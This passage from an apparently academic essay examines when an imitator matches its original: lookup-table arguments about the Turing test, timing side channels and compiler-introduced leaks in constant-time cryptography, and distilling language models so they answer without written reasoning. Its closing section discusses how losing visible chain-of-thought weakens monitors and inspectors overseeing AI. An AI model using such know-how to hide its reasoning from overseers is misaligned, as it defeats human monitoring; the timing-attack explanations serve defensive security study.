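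McDermott imagines asking Bertha to add 347 and 702, and to divide 40803 by 203. She would have to pause to think about each problem, probably longer for the division. A machine that printed its replies at a steady rate, or with random gaps, would soon be distinguishable from her. McDermott's solution is to store a time for every character in each reply, in milliseconds from the moment the question arrives. The machine starts a clock at that moment and prints each character at its stored time. McDermott calls a reply together with its times a timed string. It reproduces Bertha's pauses for arithmetic and any hesitation over her choice of words.

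The timing of the judge's typing can matter too. McDermott's judge could type "Mary had a little lamb" twice, once slowly and once quickly, and ask which was which. Someone watching the letters appear could tell, but a table that looks up messages only by their text could not. It would need a separate branch for each possible timing of each message. Even if it distinguished only ten possible gaps before each character, a 500-character message would have 10⁵⁰⁰ possible timings. McDermott avoids this by assuming that each of the judge's messages arrives all at once.

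In a footnote, he considers removing reaction times on the machine's side as well. One set of judges would conduct the interviews, and another would read the transcripts and decide who was human. He thinks this would change the rules rather drastically. It would make the machine's job easier, because the machine could print every reply instantly without the second set of judges knowing.

All these rules change what the test records. The time limit cuts the history short, and the ban on conferring prevents comparisons between separate runs. Delivering the judge's messages whole removes the judge's rhythm from the query. Timed strings include the machine's delay in the answer. Without them, a machine with the same stored words passes if judges read its replies later but fails if they watch the replies appear.

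### Turing's thirty seconds

Turing's original description of the test, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), includes pauses. In the sample questions and answers, the respondent is asked to add 34957 and 70764, pauses for about 30 seconds, and answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721. The respondent also takes 15 seconds to solve a chess problem with mate in one move. Whether or not Turing intended the arithmetic error, a faithful imitation of this respondent would have to reproduce it along with the delays. Turing also remarks that a man pretending to be a machine would do badly, because his slowness and inaccuracy at arithmetic would give him away at once.

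Turing has the answers typed so that tones of voice can't help the judge. Ideally, a teleprinter would connect the two rooms, but he also allows an intermediary to repeat the questions and answers. A teleprinter passes on the 30-second pause, but the judge couldn't detect it if an intermediary took anywhere from one to two minutes to carry each message.

Typed words can reveal more about a body than this set-up suggests. French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, compares the teletype to the screen that hides a musician from a competition jury, then finds ways around it. He would ask each candidate to press their palms together, fold the two middle fingers down against each other, and try to separate the other pairs of fingertips one at a time. People can't separate their ring fingers. A robot's designer would have no reason to build in that quirk, so a machine would need a detailed theory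 of human hands to report it.

Such questions don't help the judge detect a perfect table, which already contains Bertha's report about her fingers. Asking how long the last reply took to work out wouldn't help either, because the table also contains her answer to that, so the judge has to time the replies.

### How large the table would be

Suppose the judge's first message has 500 characters, chosen from 100 symbols. There are then 100⁵⁰⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰⁰, possible messages. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a table that used one atom per message could cover messages of only about 40 characters, since 100⁴⁰ is 10⁸⁰.

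Most of those messages are gibberish, so McDermott saves space by limiting the judge to the 10,000 most common words, with a small allowance for invented words and punctuation. That still leaves roughly 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible messages for a single turn. For comparison, he gives the volume of the observable universe as about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, a Planck length being far smaller than any particle. For about 50 exchanges, he estimates in his draft that the tree would have around 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ nodes. The figure in the published version is about 10²²²⁷⁸, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, but the difference does not affect the argument.

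How a designer builds the tree affects which resource runs out. McDermott points out that a chip needs only about 50,000 bits, or six kilobytes, to keep track of which node it has reached, but the circuitry that moves it from one node to the next would, in general, grow exponentially with the number of bits.

Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, calculates that a short test can expose a memoriser. He estimates that the universe can hold at most 10¹²⁰ bits and generously rounds this up to 10²⁰⁰. The number of possible conversations doubles with every bit the judge can send, so a table of 10²⁰⁰ bits can cover conversations of only about 670 bits. English carries roughly one bit per character, because most letters are fairly predictable from those before them. So 670 bits is about 670 characters, or some 140 words, which take less than a minute to say.

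A longer conversation would soon reach questions the table had no reply to. Shieber supposes that judges put 1,000 randomly chosen sequences of questions to a machine and pass it if it answers more than three-quarters of them sensibly. A machine that could handle fewer than half of all possible sequences would have about a 1 in 10²⁷ chance of passing.

So answers can be evidence about resources, given a limit on the machine's size. They rule out a machine that has memorised everything, but they don't show whether the remaining candidates take a microsecond or a month to answer. In a longer version of the argument, *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) notes that the size of Block's machine grows exponentially, but its search time does not.

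Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, uses a lookup table to answer people who think that no computer could ever pass the test. He supposes that two people exchange at most 10²⁰ bits before one has enough evidence that the other is conscious. A table of every such conversation would be finite, so a program that passes exists in the mathematical sense, and no theorem about uncomputable problems can show otherwise. A sceptic would instead have to argue that every program that passes needs running time, memory or program length that grows exponentially with the conversation, so that the table is essentially the best anyone can do. Aaronson sees no compelling evidence for this, and adds that even if it were true, there would be little hope of proving it with the mathematics of the time.

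None of this refutes Block, who himself estimated 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings and replied that the machine only has to be logically possible. He is arguing against the claim that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible replies. If that were true, anything with the capacity would be intelligent, including things that nobody could build, so a conceivable counterexample is enough to refute it. Shieber grants this, and argues for the slightly different claim that no machine small enough to exist could pass by memorising.

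The same reply applies to time and resources, because a lookup table only has to be conceivable to show that equal answers don't imply equal delays or equal use of memory. But people choosing between real imitators also want to know which differences can arise in machines that someone could build, and no one could build a table for an hour's conversation.

### Smaller tables, and who did the work

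A table for Turing's addition question is easy to build. There are ten billion ordered pairs of whole numbers below 100,000, and each sum fits in three bytes, so the table takes up 30 gigabytes and would fit on a memory card. To imitate the respondent in Turing's example, it would also have to store a pause with every sum. Pauses of up to an hour, stored in milliseconds, need another three bytes each, which would double the table to 60 gigabytes.

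Such a table saves work only when someone asks a question. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) makes the general point that enough memory can reduce computing to a minimum, but somebody still has to fill the memory. If Turing's respondent filled it at 30 seconds a sum, without a break, the job would take about 9,500 years. A computer could fill in the correct sums in a minute or so, but it would still need a source for the respondent's pauses and mistakes.

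McDermott illustrates how the work of replying can be done in advance. At first, one actor plays Bertha and answers each message as it arrives. McDermott then replaces the actor with 10³⁶⁷ tiny actors, each of whom records a reply to one possible message before the judge has typed anything. With 10⁷³⁴ actors, the troupe can stay two messages ahead, and with enough of them it can record the whole tree in advance. The judge may have the same conversation every time, but the single actor thinks only about the message that arrives, while almost all of the troupe's recorded replies are never used.

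A lookup isn't always quick. No signal travels faster than light, so a table that must reply within a second has to keep all its entries within half a light-second of the questioner, or about 150,000 kilometres. If we ignore gravity, a sphere of that radius filled with solid matter holds about 10⁵⁴ atoms. At one atom per entry, that is enough for first messages of 27 characters. A larger table would take longer to reply, however simple each search is.

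Running a program faster also takes more energy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes an estimate by the physicist Frank Tipler of the power needed to run a human-level program by hand. He supposes that the program fills 100 million books and that the operator has to take each one down, glance through it and put it back, all within 100 seconds. Just moving the books that fast would need 3 × 10¹¹ megawatts, the output of 300 million large nuclear power stations. By the same arithmetic, an operator who took eleven and a half days to reach the same answer would need only about 300 kilowatts.

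McDermott thinks the full table might be an optimised mind. Programmers often make a program longer to make it faster, for example by writing out a repeated step three times instead of looping back to it. McDermott proves that a program modelling Bertha for an hour could be turned into the table by a long series of such changes, none of which alters its behaviour. If the original program had beliefs, he sees no plausible point in the series at which it would lose them. Block would presumably say that the processing in the final table is too simple to count as thought. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, another reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

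### The same answers or the same algorithm

Psychologists have a similar problem with people, because people's answers don't directly show how they got them. In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished two ways a computer model can match a person. The model and the person are weakly equivalent if they give the same answers to the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent if they also get those answers by the same algorithm, meaning the same steps built from the same basic operations. Bertha and the table are at best weakly equivalent. Query equivalence is a form of weak equivalence that accounts for probabilities and earlier exchanges.

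The distinction still matters when testing AI systems. *Beyond Behavior* (Konigsberg, 2026) cites Pylyshyn and Block to support the complaint that we can't tell from a benchmark score whether a system reasons its way to an answer or retrieves it. Response times are one kind of evidence that could help.

The questions "What's 347 + 702?" and "What's 347 × 702?" each have 17 characters, so a machine that follows a tree one character at a time, as in one of McDermott's versions, takes 17 steps to reach either reply. Someone with pencil and paper adds three columns for the sum, but has to do at least six one-digit multiplications and then an addition for the product. If a system takes much longer over the product, and longer still over products with more digits, it may well be using the method people learn at school. If it takes the same time over all of them, it probably isn't using that method.

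The pattern of reply times across questions is better evidence about the algorithm than raw speed is. A faster chip shortens every reply, but it should still leave harder problems taking longer than easier ones. A matching pattern doesn't prove that two systems use the same algorithm, however. Two clerks who search the same card index, one from the front and the other from the back, take the same time on average despite using different procedures.

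If a table can store delays, matching response times don't show that it computes its answers as the original does. McDermott's table reproduces Bertha's pauses over the sum and the division to the millisecond, but it does no arithmetic. An experimenter who compared the response times would find exactly the pattern expected of someone who adds and divides as she does. The more accurately the builders copy the pauses, the stronger this misleading evidence becomes.

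A machine can also generate the delays as it goes, by working out the answer at once, estimating how long a person would need, and waiting. Pylyshyn suspected that people did something similar in experiments in the 1970s. Participants memorised a map and then shifted their attention from one place on it to another in their minds. They took longer when the places were farther apart, and some psychologists concluded that mental pictures have a spatial layout. Pylyshyn objected that people know roughly how long it takes to look across a real map and might be reproducing that time. He proposed checking whether the pattern changes with people's beliefs or with how they understand the task. If it does, it probably comes from what they know rather than from the fixed workings of their minds.

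That check cannot detect the table, because the table also contains whatever Bertha would have done under the changed instructions. Detecting it would require opening the machine.

A machine can delay its replies to imitate a slower one, but it can't reply faster than it can produce an answer. Turing writes that one digital computer can do the work of any other, "considerations of speed apart", but adds that to mimic another machine in his game it must also work fast enough. Timing a reply therefore gives only an upper limit on how long the machine needed. If a reply comes after 30 seconds, the machine needed no more than 30 seconds after the question arrived, and it may have needed only a millionth of a second.

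Waiting doesn't make the machine a full copy either. A processor that looks up a sum and then sits idle uses less electricity than one that calculates for the whole 30 seconds, and a power meter would show the difference. The builders could make the idle processor do pointless work until the meter readings matched, but measuring its memory could still reveal a difference.

Strong equivalence wouldn't guarantee equal delays, because it concerns the steps and not how long each one takes. A person and a processor can both add 34957 and 70764 column by column, carrying the same digits. The person may take half a minute, while the processor finishes in well under a thousandth of a second. This difference matters little in conversation, but in cryptographic code, far smaller ones can let an attacker recover a secret key.

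## A compiled program that gives the same answers at different speeds

A compiler translates the source code people write into machine code that a processor can run. Here the source is the original and the machine code is its imitator. Some compilers, such as CompCert for the language C, have not only been tested but also come with a machine-checked proof that their output behaves as the source prescribes.

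Such proofs usually leave out time. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2025) points out that a compiler could not optimise code at all if it had to preserve every detail of how the source uses the processor. People use optimising compilers to get the same answers sooner. *Software-Hardware Contract for Side Channel Defenses* (Yan, 2025) similarly describes a processor's instruction set as a contract for correct results, and finds no explicit contract for timing.

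### A password check that stops early

Yan's textbook example is a program that compares a guess with a stored password, one character at a time, and rejects the guess at the first wrong character. A safer version always checks every character before answering. The two versions give the same answer to every guess, so they are query-equivalent, but the early-stopping version takes slightly longer for each correct character at the start of the guess.

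If the password is eight lowercase letters, someone who sees only the verdicts faces 26⁸ possibilities, or about 209 billion. Someone who can also time the replies can tell how many opening letters are right, and so can find the letters one at a time, with at most 26 guesses for each and 208 in all. At one guess a second, this reduces the search from up to 6,600 years to under four minutes. Real timings are noisy, but even repeating each guess a thousand times would take less than two and a half days in total.

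The early-stopping check breaks the condition that a program reveals only its answer, because the guesser chooses the next query partly from the delay. A guesser who can measure the delays precisely enough is certain to log in within 208 guesses. With the safer check, the same number of guesses has about a one in a billion chance of finding a randomly chosen password. The transcript records a successful login, so the transcripts differ greatly even though the two programs give the same answer to every query.

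A compiler can introduce the early stop by itself. In *Secure compilation of side-channel countermeasures*, Barthe, Grégoire and Laporte give the example of a programmer who tests whether two strings are equal. That line of source code doesn't look as if it could leak information, but the compiled program may run a loop that exits at the first difference.

Yan's first repair checks every character but carries out an extra instruction whenever one is wrong, so its running time can still depend on the password. The final repair uses arithmetic to combine each comparison with a running result, so the processor performs the same operations whether or not the characters match. Cryptographers call such code constant-time. Pornin (2025) admits in *Constant-Time Code* that the name is misleading, because the running time may vary as long as nobody can infer anything about a secret from it, even statistically.

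### How compilers undo the precaution

Constant-time code often has to choose between two values according to a secret bit. An ordinary "if" would make the processor branch, running different instructions depending on the bit. To run the same instructions either way, programmers turn the bit into a mask, a number whose binary digits are all ones or all zeros, and use it to keep one value and blank out the other.

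An optimising compiler may recognise the pattern and put the branch back. In June 2024, Purnal reported in *Compiler-introduced timing leak in Kyber reference implementation* that this had happened to the reference code for ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys that is meant to withstand quantum computers. One function in that code expands a secret 256-bit message into 256 numbers, each either zero or a fixed constant. The source used masks, but versions 15 to 18 of Clang, a widely used C compiler, turned them into a branch on each secret bit under some settings, including one that makes programs smaller. Under two other common settings, the compiled program contained both a branching version of the function and a safe one, and seemed to run the safe one.

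The leak was small. According to PQShield, the company where Purnal found it, the affected function runs once in an operation that takes more than 100,000 processor cycles. But Purnal's demonstration, which timed only whole operations, recovered a complete secret key for the smallest version of ML-KEM in under ten minutes on a laptop. The maintainers patched the reference code, and PQShield notified the libraries that had copied it. One of them, liboqs, fixed the leak in version 0.10.1, according to the US vulnerability database's entry *CVE-2024-36405* (2024).

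The patch moved the choice between the two values into a separate file, where the compiler couldn't see that the condition had only two possible values. Within two hours, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein asked in the same discussion whether the patch would fail as soon as someone turned on optimisation across files. He preferred to mix in a variable that is always zero but the compiler has to treat as unpredictable. He also recommended inspecting the machine code, and later that month his benchmarking project began doing so automatically for 1,307 implementations. A clean result doesn't guarantee safety, because the tests may not reach every path through a program.

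Pornin describes a similar case in BearSSL, a cryptographic library. One of its functions copies one array over another only if a secret number isn't zero. Its masks worked around 2015, but a 2024 version of Clang replaced the whole calculation with code that tests the secret number and calls the standard copying routine only if the number isn't zero. "This is not a compiler defect", Pornin writes. Compilers are meant to find such shortcuts, and most programs benefit from them.

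Pornin then writes a more convoluted mask, based on the fact that the fourth power of any whole number not divisible by five leaves a remainder of one when divided by five. That defeated the compiler, but the safety of such code depends on how much the compiler can work out. Pornin calls this way of writing code "a fool's errand" and expects later versions of the compiler to work out this mask.

Other compiled programs have the same problem. In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) compiled eight cryptographic libraries for six kinds of processor, using many versions of two common compilers. They ran each program repeatedly in an emulator, changing only the secret key, and compared the instructions it ran and the memory it accessed. Of 5,716 compiled programs, 7.5% had a branch that depended on the key and 6.4% had a memory access that did. They had tried to filter out leaks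 already present in the source code, so these figures mostly reflect leaks the compilers introduced.

The affected libraries included HACL*, whose source code has been formally proved free of such leaks. This is the most telling result, because the proof gave no protection once an ordinary compiler had translated the code. Not every dependence is exploitable, and results were better for mainstream processors than for less common ones. However, Schneider and colleagues made only eight recordings per experiment and may have missed rarer leaks.

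### Adding the leak to what counts as observed

One remedy is to record more than the answers. Barthe and colleagues attach to each run a leakage trace, which lists the outcome of every branch and every memory address the program touches, but not the values stored there. They then divide the program's input into a public part p and a secret part s. If L(p, s) is the trace that results, the program is constant-time when

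L(p, s) = L(p, s′) for every p, s and s′.

In other words, changing only the secret never changes the trace. Their full definition compares the two runs step by step and requires that neither finish before the other.

Suppose the guess "cat" is public and the password is secret. If the password is "dog", the early-stopping check records one mismatch and ends. If it is "cab", the check records two matches and then a mismatch. The traces differ, so the program isn't constant-time. The arithmetic version reads the same three pairs of addresses and runs its loop three times for either password, so its traces are identical.

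Under this definition, the machine code's trace can differ from the source's. An imitator built to be faster could never have the same timing as the original, but it can run at any speed that doesn't depend on the secret. Barthe and colleagues say that a proof strategy requiring equal traces fails for most optimisations. For example, if a program has more variables than the processor has registers (the small stores it calculates with), the compiler moves some variables to memory. This adds addresses to the trace that weren't in the source's, but they are at fixed positions, so they reveal nothing about the secret.

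Their main theorem says when compilation keeps a constant-time program constant-time. In its simplest form, each step of the source corresponds to one step of the machine code, and the source program must never get stuck before it finishes. Two further conditions have to hold:

- The machine code computes what the source computes, step by step. This is the usual meaning of a correct compiler.
- Take two source runs at the same point in the program, and the two machine-code runs that correspond to them. If the source runs leak the same thing in their next step, the machine-code runs leak the same thing as each other, and each pair is again at a shared point.

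The proof starts with two machine-code runs that have the same public input and different secrets. Each has a matching source run by the correctness condition. The source is constant-time, so the two source runs leak the same thing at every step. The other condition then guarantees that the machine-code runs have the same first leak and are still at the same point, so it applies again at each later step until both runs end. More general versions of the theorem let one source step correspond to several machine-code steps or to none.

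Clang's compilation of ML-KEM violates the condition about leaks. Two runs of the source code that apply a mask to different secret bits leak the same information, but the compiled runs take different branches and so leak different information. The compiled code still computes the right numbers, so it meets the ordinary correctness condition.

Conoly and colleagues use a shorter argument for simple compiler passes. If the source's trace is a function f of the public input p, and the compiled trace is a function g of the source's trace, then the compiled trace is g(f(p)), which doesn't depend on the secret. In their example, a program reads a username and a passphrase and may leak only the username. The same f has to work for every passphrase. If f could change with the passphrase, it could return the passphrase itself, and a program that leaked it would count as leaking only the username.

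They needed stronger conditions for choices that a programming language leaves to the compiler, such as where in memory to put a temporary buffer. A compiler could in principle make such a choice depend on a secret, and a correctness proof that allowed any of the options would still hold. Their machine-checked theorem covers the whole translation from a C-like language to machine code.

Proofs like these exist for compilers that people can use. According to the survey *Formalization of security* (2026), they cover a slightly modified CompCert and the compiler for Jasmin, a language for cryptographic code. But Schneider and colleagues note that Linux distributions build their cryptographic libraries with ordinary compilers. Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025) describes a new built-in operation that tells Clang, one such compiler,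 to compile a choice between two values without branches. Programmers can then state this requirement directly instead of hiding the choice from the compiler. Alexandre (2026) was still revising one of the patches, *Native ct.select support for ARM64*, in May 2026.

### Leaks that the model omits

These proofs cover only what the leakage trace lists, and researchers have had to revise that list, as *SoK: The Constant Time Model* (Brumley, 2026) recounts. A model from 2004–2005 recorded which instructions ran but not which data addresses they used. That suited the simple chips in smart cards, where every memory access took the same time. Larger processors keep recently used data in a cache, a small and fast memory, so the time an access takes can reveal which address the program used before. Attacks that used these timings recovered keys, and researchers then added data addresses to the list.

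Intel then promoted a looser rule. A cache handles memory in blocks called cache lines, and the rule allowed a secret to determine which part of a cache line a program read. Several researchers had warned against this in 2005. About a decade later, an attack called CacheBleed recovered a key from code that followed Intel's rule.

The usual list of branches and memory addresses omits how long each instruction takes. On some processors, multiplication or division takes longer for some numbers than for others. Athalye, Kaashoek and colleagues, in *Leakage models are a leaky abstraction*, cite code in the OpenSSL library that was provably secure under a model that listed only branches and addresses, but insecure under one that also included variable-time arithmetic.

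Ganz, Knothe and colleagues (2026), in *FreeSBee*, show how much the verdict depends on the model. They used a modified CompCert to remove secret-dependent branches from the decryption code of an electronic door opener. One function in it skipped its work whenever a secret-dependent number was zero, which happened about once in 256 calls, and decrypting a block called it 144 times. They then calculated the shortest and longest possible decryption times under six models of the processor, in thousands of cycles:

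| What the model assumes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Every instruction and memory access takes one cycle | 64.1–105.6 | 200.1 |
| Some regions of memory are slower | 154.4–251.7 | 475.2 |
| The same, with a cache for instructions | 56.9–84.0 | 144.5–148.7 |
| The same, with a cache for data | 142.7–335.5 | 452.0–556.1 |
| Multiplication always takes five cycles | 18.9–36.2 | 67.3 |
| Multiplication takes two to seven cycles | 18.9–38.5 | 63.8–69.6 |

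The repaired code is constant-time in the three models that give a single figure, but may not be in the others. In every model, it is also slower than the original code at its slowest. A range doesn't prove that the variation depends on the secret, so Ganz and colleagues also timed the program on a real processor. The repair cut the standard deviation from 78.8 cycles to 19.3, but some statistical tests still detected a difference between inputs. Ganz and colleagues attributed this difference to the data cache, and removed it by making the program read every cache line of a lookup table each time it needed one entry.

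Athalye and colleagues propose checking the program against the processor's circuit design, cycle by cycle, instead of using leakage models. Their tool proved that a program for signing messages took the same number of cycles whatever the private key. The slowest check took 24 hours for a small embedded processor. They had not yet tried desktop or server chips, which are far more complicated and whose designs manufacturers seldom publish. Pornin expects the problem to grow as processors themselves translate and optimise the machine code they receive, by methods outsiders can't inspect.

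Arm processors have a setting under which certain instructions take the same time whatever data they handle, and Intel processors have a similar one. Tatham (2025), an Arm engineer, pointed out in a review of the Clang work, *Add llvm.ct.select intrinsic with generic SelectionDAG lowering*, that this holds only while the setting is on. Even a fixed number of cycles doesn't guarantee a fixed time. Many processors change their clock speed according to how much power they are using, which can depend on the data, and an attack called Hertzbleed exploits this.

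## Models distilled to answer without their working

In the network-security example, H recommended changing the routers' password after reading what several copies of X had found. If that advice had been wrong, an inspector could have read the same answers and looked for the mistake. One copy might have misread a configuration file and reported that the factory password was still in use when someone had already replaced it. The inspector could correct that answer, ask H again and see whether the recommendation changed.

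This works because H learns the facts about the network only from the copies' written answers. The record narrows the search to one small question, although it doesn't show how each copy reached its answer.

A model distilled from the tree gives only the recommendation. If it is query-equivalent to the tree, it is exactly as likely to give wrong advice, but it produces no answer about the router for the inspector to correct. Since Christiano and colleagues' toy experiments, several groups have removed the working from language models and measured what the models could still do.

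### Taking the working out a little at a time

Language models write in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. A model's chain of thought is the working it writes before its answer. Models usually do better on hard problems when they write a chain of thought, but they produce tokens one at a time, so long working delays the answer.

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, start with a model that has learned to write out long multiplication. For 12 × 34, the working is 48 + 360 and the answer is 408. They delete the first token of the working from the training examples and train the model further, then delete the next token, and continue until none of the working is left. In their main experiments, they remove eight tokens in each pass through the training data.

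Write x for the question, z₁, …, zₘ for the tokens of working and y for the answer. Training raises, in turn,

- P(z₁, …, zₘ, y | x) with all the working,
- P(zₛ₊₁, …, zₘ, y | x) once s tokens are gone, and
- P(y | x) at the end.

The last line is also the objective for a model trained without any working. The two models differ in their starting point, since Deng and colleagues' model can already multiply when it reaches this stage.

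GPT-2 Small, a language model with 117 million parameters, typically uses 246 tokens of working to multiply two nine-digit numbers, and it gets every test problem right. Once it has been trained to answer without the working, it gets 99% right and answers 11 times faster. If it is trained without working from the start, it gets none right.

On GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems, accuracy fell further. Mistral 7B, a larger model, scored 68% with its working, 51% after training had removed the working, and 38% when trained without any. The first two versions must therefore differ on at least 17% of the problems, so they are far from query-equivalent.

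The training is also delicate. In two runs on nine-digit numbers, differing only in random seed, one model learned to multiply without working and the other never recovered from a drop in accuracy. Deleting the working from the end instead of the beginning gave much worse results. Deng and colleagues suspect that the network can spread early steps across all the positions of the question, while later steps, which depend on the early ones, have to fit into the few positions left.

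An earlier method, described in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), trained an extra network to predict the internal states of a model that was writing out its working. It scored 10% on five-digit multiplication, compared with 95% for gradual deletion.

*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a theory of gradual deletion for a toy problem whose working forms a tree. The problem is parity, or whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of ones. With eight bits, a model can find the parity of four pairs, combine those results into two, and combine the two into the answer, which takes seven steps if it writes them one at a time. Training blanks out the steps in growing batches that follow the levels of the tree, until only the final answer is left. A question tree has the same shape, but its questions are much less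 regular than parity.

### Training on the answers alone

In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) never show the student any working. The title borrows psychologists' names for slow, deliberate thinking (System 2) and quick, automatic thinking (System 1). The researchers run Llama-2-70B-chat with a slow procedure that needs extra steps or several separate prompts, keep only each question and its final answer, and train the same model to give that answer directly. X learns from its question tree in much the same way.

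One of the slow procedures, Branch-Solve-Merge, even resembles a small question tree. Its job is to judge which of two replies to a user is better. The model lists criteria for the judgement, scores the replies on each criterion separately, and averages the scores. The other procedures rephrase the question, strip misleading material out of it, or write a chain of thought. Yu and colleagues report these scores and average numbers of generated tokens:

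| Task | Score, slow | Score, distilled | Tokens, slow | Tokens, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | 44.5% | 98.0% | 41.5 | 25.5 |
| Following a coin through several flips | 77.2% | 75.7% | 112.4 | 50.3 |
| Trivia questions with biased wording | 76.0% | 81.3% | 147 | 56 |
| Judging replies (agreement with people) | 49.1% | 58.4% | 2,117.8 | 4 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 52.8% | 7.1% | 270 | 18 |

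The distilled judge generates four tokens instead of about 2,100 and agrees with people more often. But a user whose reply lost can no longer find out whether it lost on accuracy, tone or something else.

The better score also means that the distilled judge isn't an exact copy of the slow judge. Its agreement with people is 9.3 percentage points higher, so the two judges' verdicts must differ in at least 9.3% of cases. A filter on the training data probably explains part of the difference. Yu and colleagues ran the slow judge on each pair of replies in both orders and kept only the pairs for which it chose the same winner. On a test set, swapping the order changed the slow judge's verdict 30.4% of the time and the distilled judge's only 12.2% of the time. Most people would prefer the distilled judge, but an exact imitator would have changed its verdict as often as the slow judge did.

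On school maths the method failed badly, while Deng and colleagues reached 51% on the same collection of problems with a much smaller model. Their model learned from written working before learning to answer without it, which may explain the gap. But they also had about 378,000 training examples, compared with 7,461 for the method here, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause. It still gives some reason to doubt that a model like X could always learn a hard skill from final answers alone.

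More recent work starts from reasoning models, which developers train with rewards to write long chains of thought. Jiang, Lu and colleagues find in *Teach Small Models to Reason by Curriculum Distillation* that such models can solve hard problems with little more computation than a direct answer requires, while ordinary language models perform much worse when they have to rely on their own reasoning.

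A model can even skip the thinking without any retraining. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) compares one long attempt at each problem, with thinking, to several short attempts without it, from which a proof checker picks out any that succeed. On a set of formal mathematics problems, the short attempts solved 36.4% using about 190,000 tokens in total, and the long attempts solved 34.8% using about 744,000. Losing the thinking does little harm here because the checker can verify the finished proof, but no such checker exists for advice about a router.

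### Matching the effort as well as the answer

Reasoning models might look promising to a developer who wants an imitator to match a person's effort as well as the person's answers. For *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues gave people and models the same problems. They timed the people to the millisecond and counted the models' thinking tokens. They didn't use the models' running time because it depends more on the hardware than on the effort a problem takes, as MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains.

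The final version, from 2025, covered seven kinds of problem. Arithmetic was the least demanding for both people and models, and puzzles about transforming coloured grids were the most. Within a kind of problem, the correlation between the time people took and the number of tokens one model, DeepSeek-R1, used averaged 0.57. Across the seven kinds it was 0.97, according to Hu and Wang's (2026) summary in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*.

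A correlation of 0.57 accounts for about a third of the variation between problems. The correlation of 0.97 is much higher, but it compares only seven averages. Neither figure measures the amount of effort. A machine that took exactly a thousandth of a person's time on every problem would correlate perfectly with that person, even though timing them would still distinguish the two.

Some of the correlation could also come from reading time, since long questions take people longer to read whether or not they are hard. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tests problems that ask for the best explanation of some facts, and finds a correlation of 0.67 between a question's length and people's response times. After controlling for length, it still finds a clear link between response times and thinking tokens for at least one large model, GPT-OSS-120B.

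People and models can also differ in how they decide when to stop. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, points out that opposite stopping policies can produce the same correlation between effort and difficulty. The difference shows up only when separate attempts at the same problem are compared. Comparing an imitator's effort with its original's therefore requires repeated attempts at each problem, not only averages.

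Hu and Wang tested whether the match with human times depends on how much effort a user asks for. They ran two GPT-OSS models at low, medium and high effort on six kinds of problem, and the correlations hardly changed. This isn't very surprising, since the setting barely changed the number of tokens used on arithmetic and changed it only modestly elsewhere. Their comparisons of easy and hard sums are more informative. People usually took longer on sums with a carry, an extra digit or a third number, and the models used more tokens on the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons across all the manipulations.

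Distillation weakens the match between a model's effort and the time people take. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) looks at smaller models trained to reproduce DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. The average correlation with human times was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1, while the small models' average fell from 0.53 before distillation to 0.34 after it. The first half of the title is a Chinese idiom about a man who tried to copy how people walked in the city of Handan, failed, and forgot his own way of walking. The students copied the form of their teacher's working, but their effort matched human difficulty less closely than before. It also became less like the teacher's, so an imitator can fail to reproduce the original's pattern of effort even when its training includes the working.

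### What the lost working was worth

Some researchers doubt that the written working was worth much to begin with. De Varda and Fedorenko's team observed that it often contains errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right, and concluded that the real computation probably happens in some form other than language. Hu and Wang describe two further criticisms. One group of researchers found that models wrote long chains of thought for problems as trivial as 2 + 2, and suspected that they had learned to be wordy. Another critic argued that the written steps may help the model produce its next tokens without describing what it computes. If so, readers don't lose sight of the computation when a model drops the steps, because the steps never showed it.

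De Varda and colleagues replied that people's accounts of their own thinking don't directly reveal it either. Hu and Wang accept this, and add that if the working played no part in reaching the answer, its length would be unlikely to track the difficulty of a sum as closely as the number of tokens did in their experiment. But this is evidence about the length of the working, which can be right even when the stated reasons are wrong.

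Overseers use the working despite these doubts. If a model writes that it is about to delete a log file, a monitor can stop it, however unreliable the rest of the text is. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a UK AI Security Institute report based partly on 25 expert interviews, divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Written reasoning can help with each. The institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their models "lose interpretable intermediate steps", and suggest either examining the models' internal states or training a model that can answer both with and without working.

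The doubts about faithfulness seem to apply less to a question tree. A single network can write one thing while computing its answer in another way. In Branch-Solve-Merge, the last step averages the scores, so they determine the verdict and anyone can redo the calculation. H's final step isn't a formula, but H relies on written answers for facts about the network, so an inspector can change one of those answers and see how H's conclusion is affected. Distilling a tree therefore destroys better evidence of how the answer was reached than distilling one model's chain of thought does, though the model that wrote each score or sub-answer remains as opaque as before.

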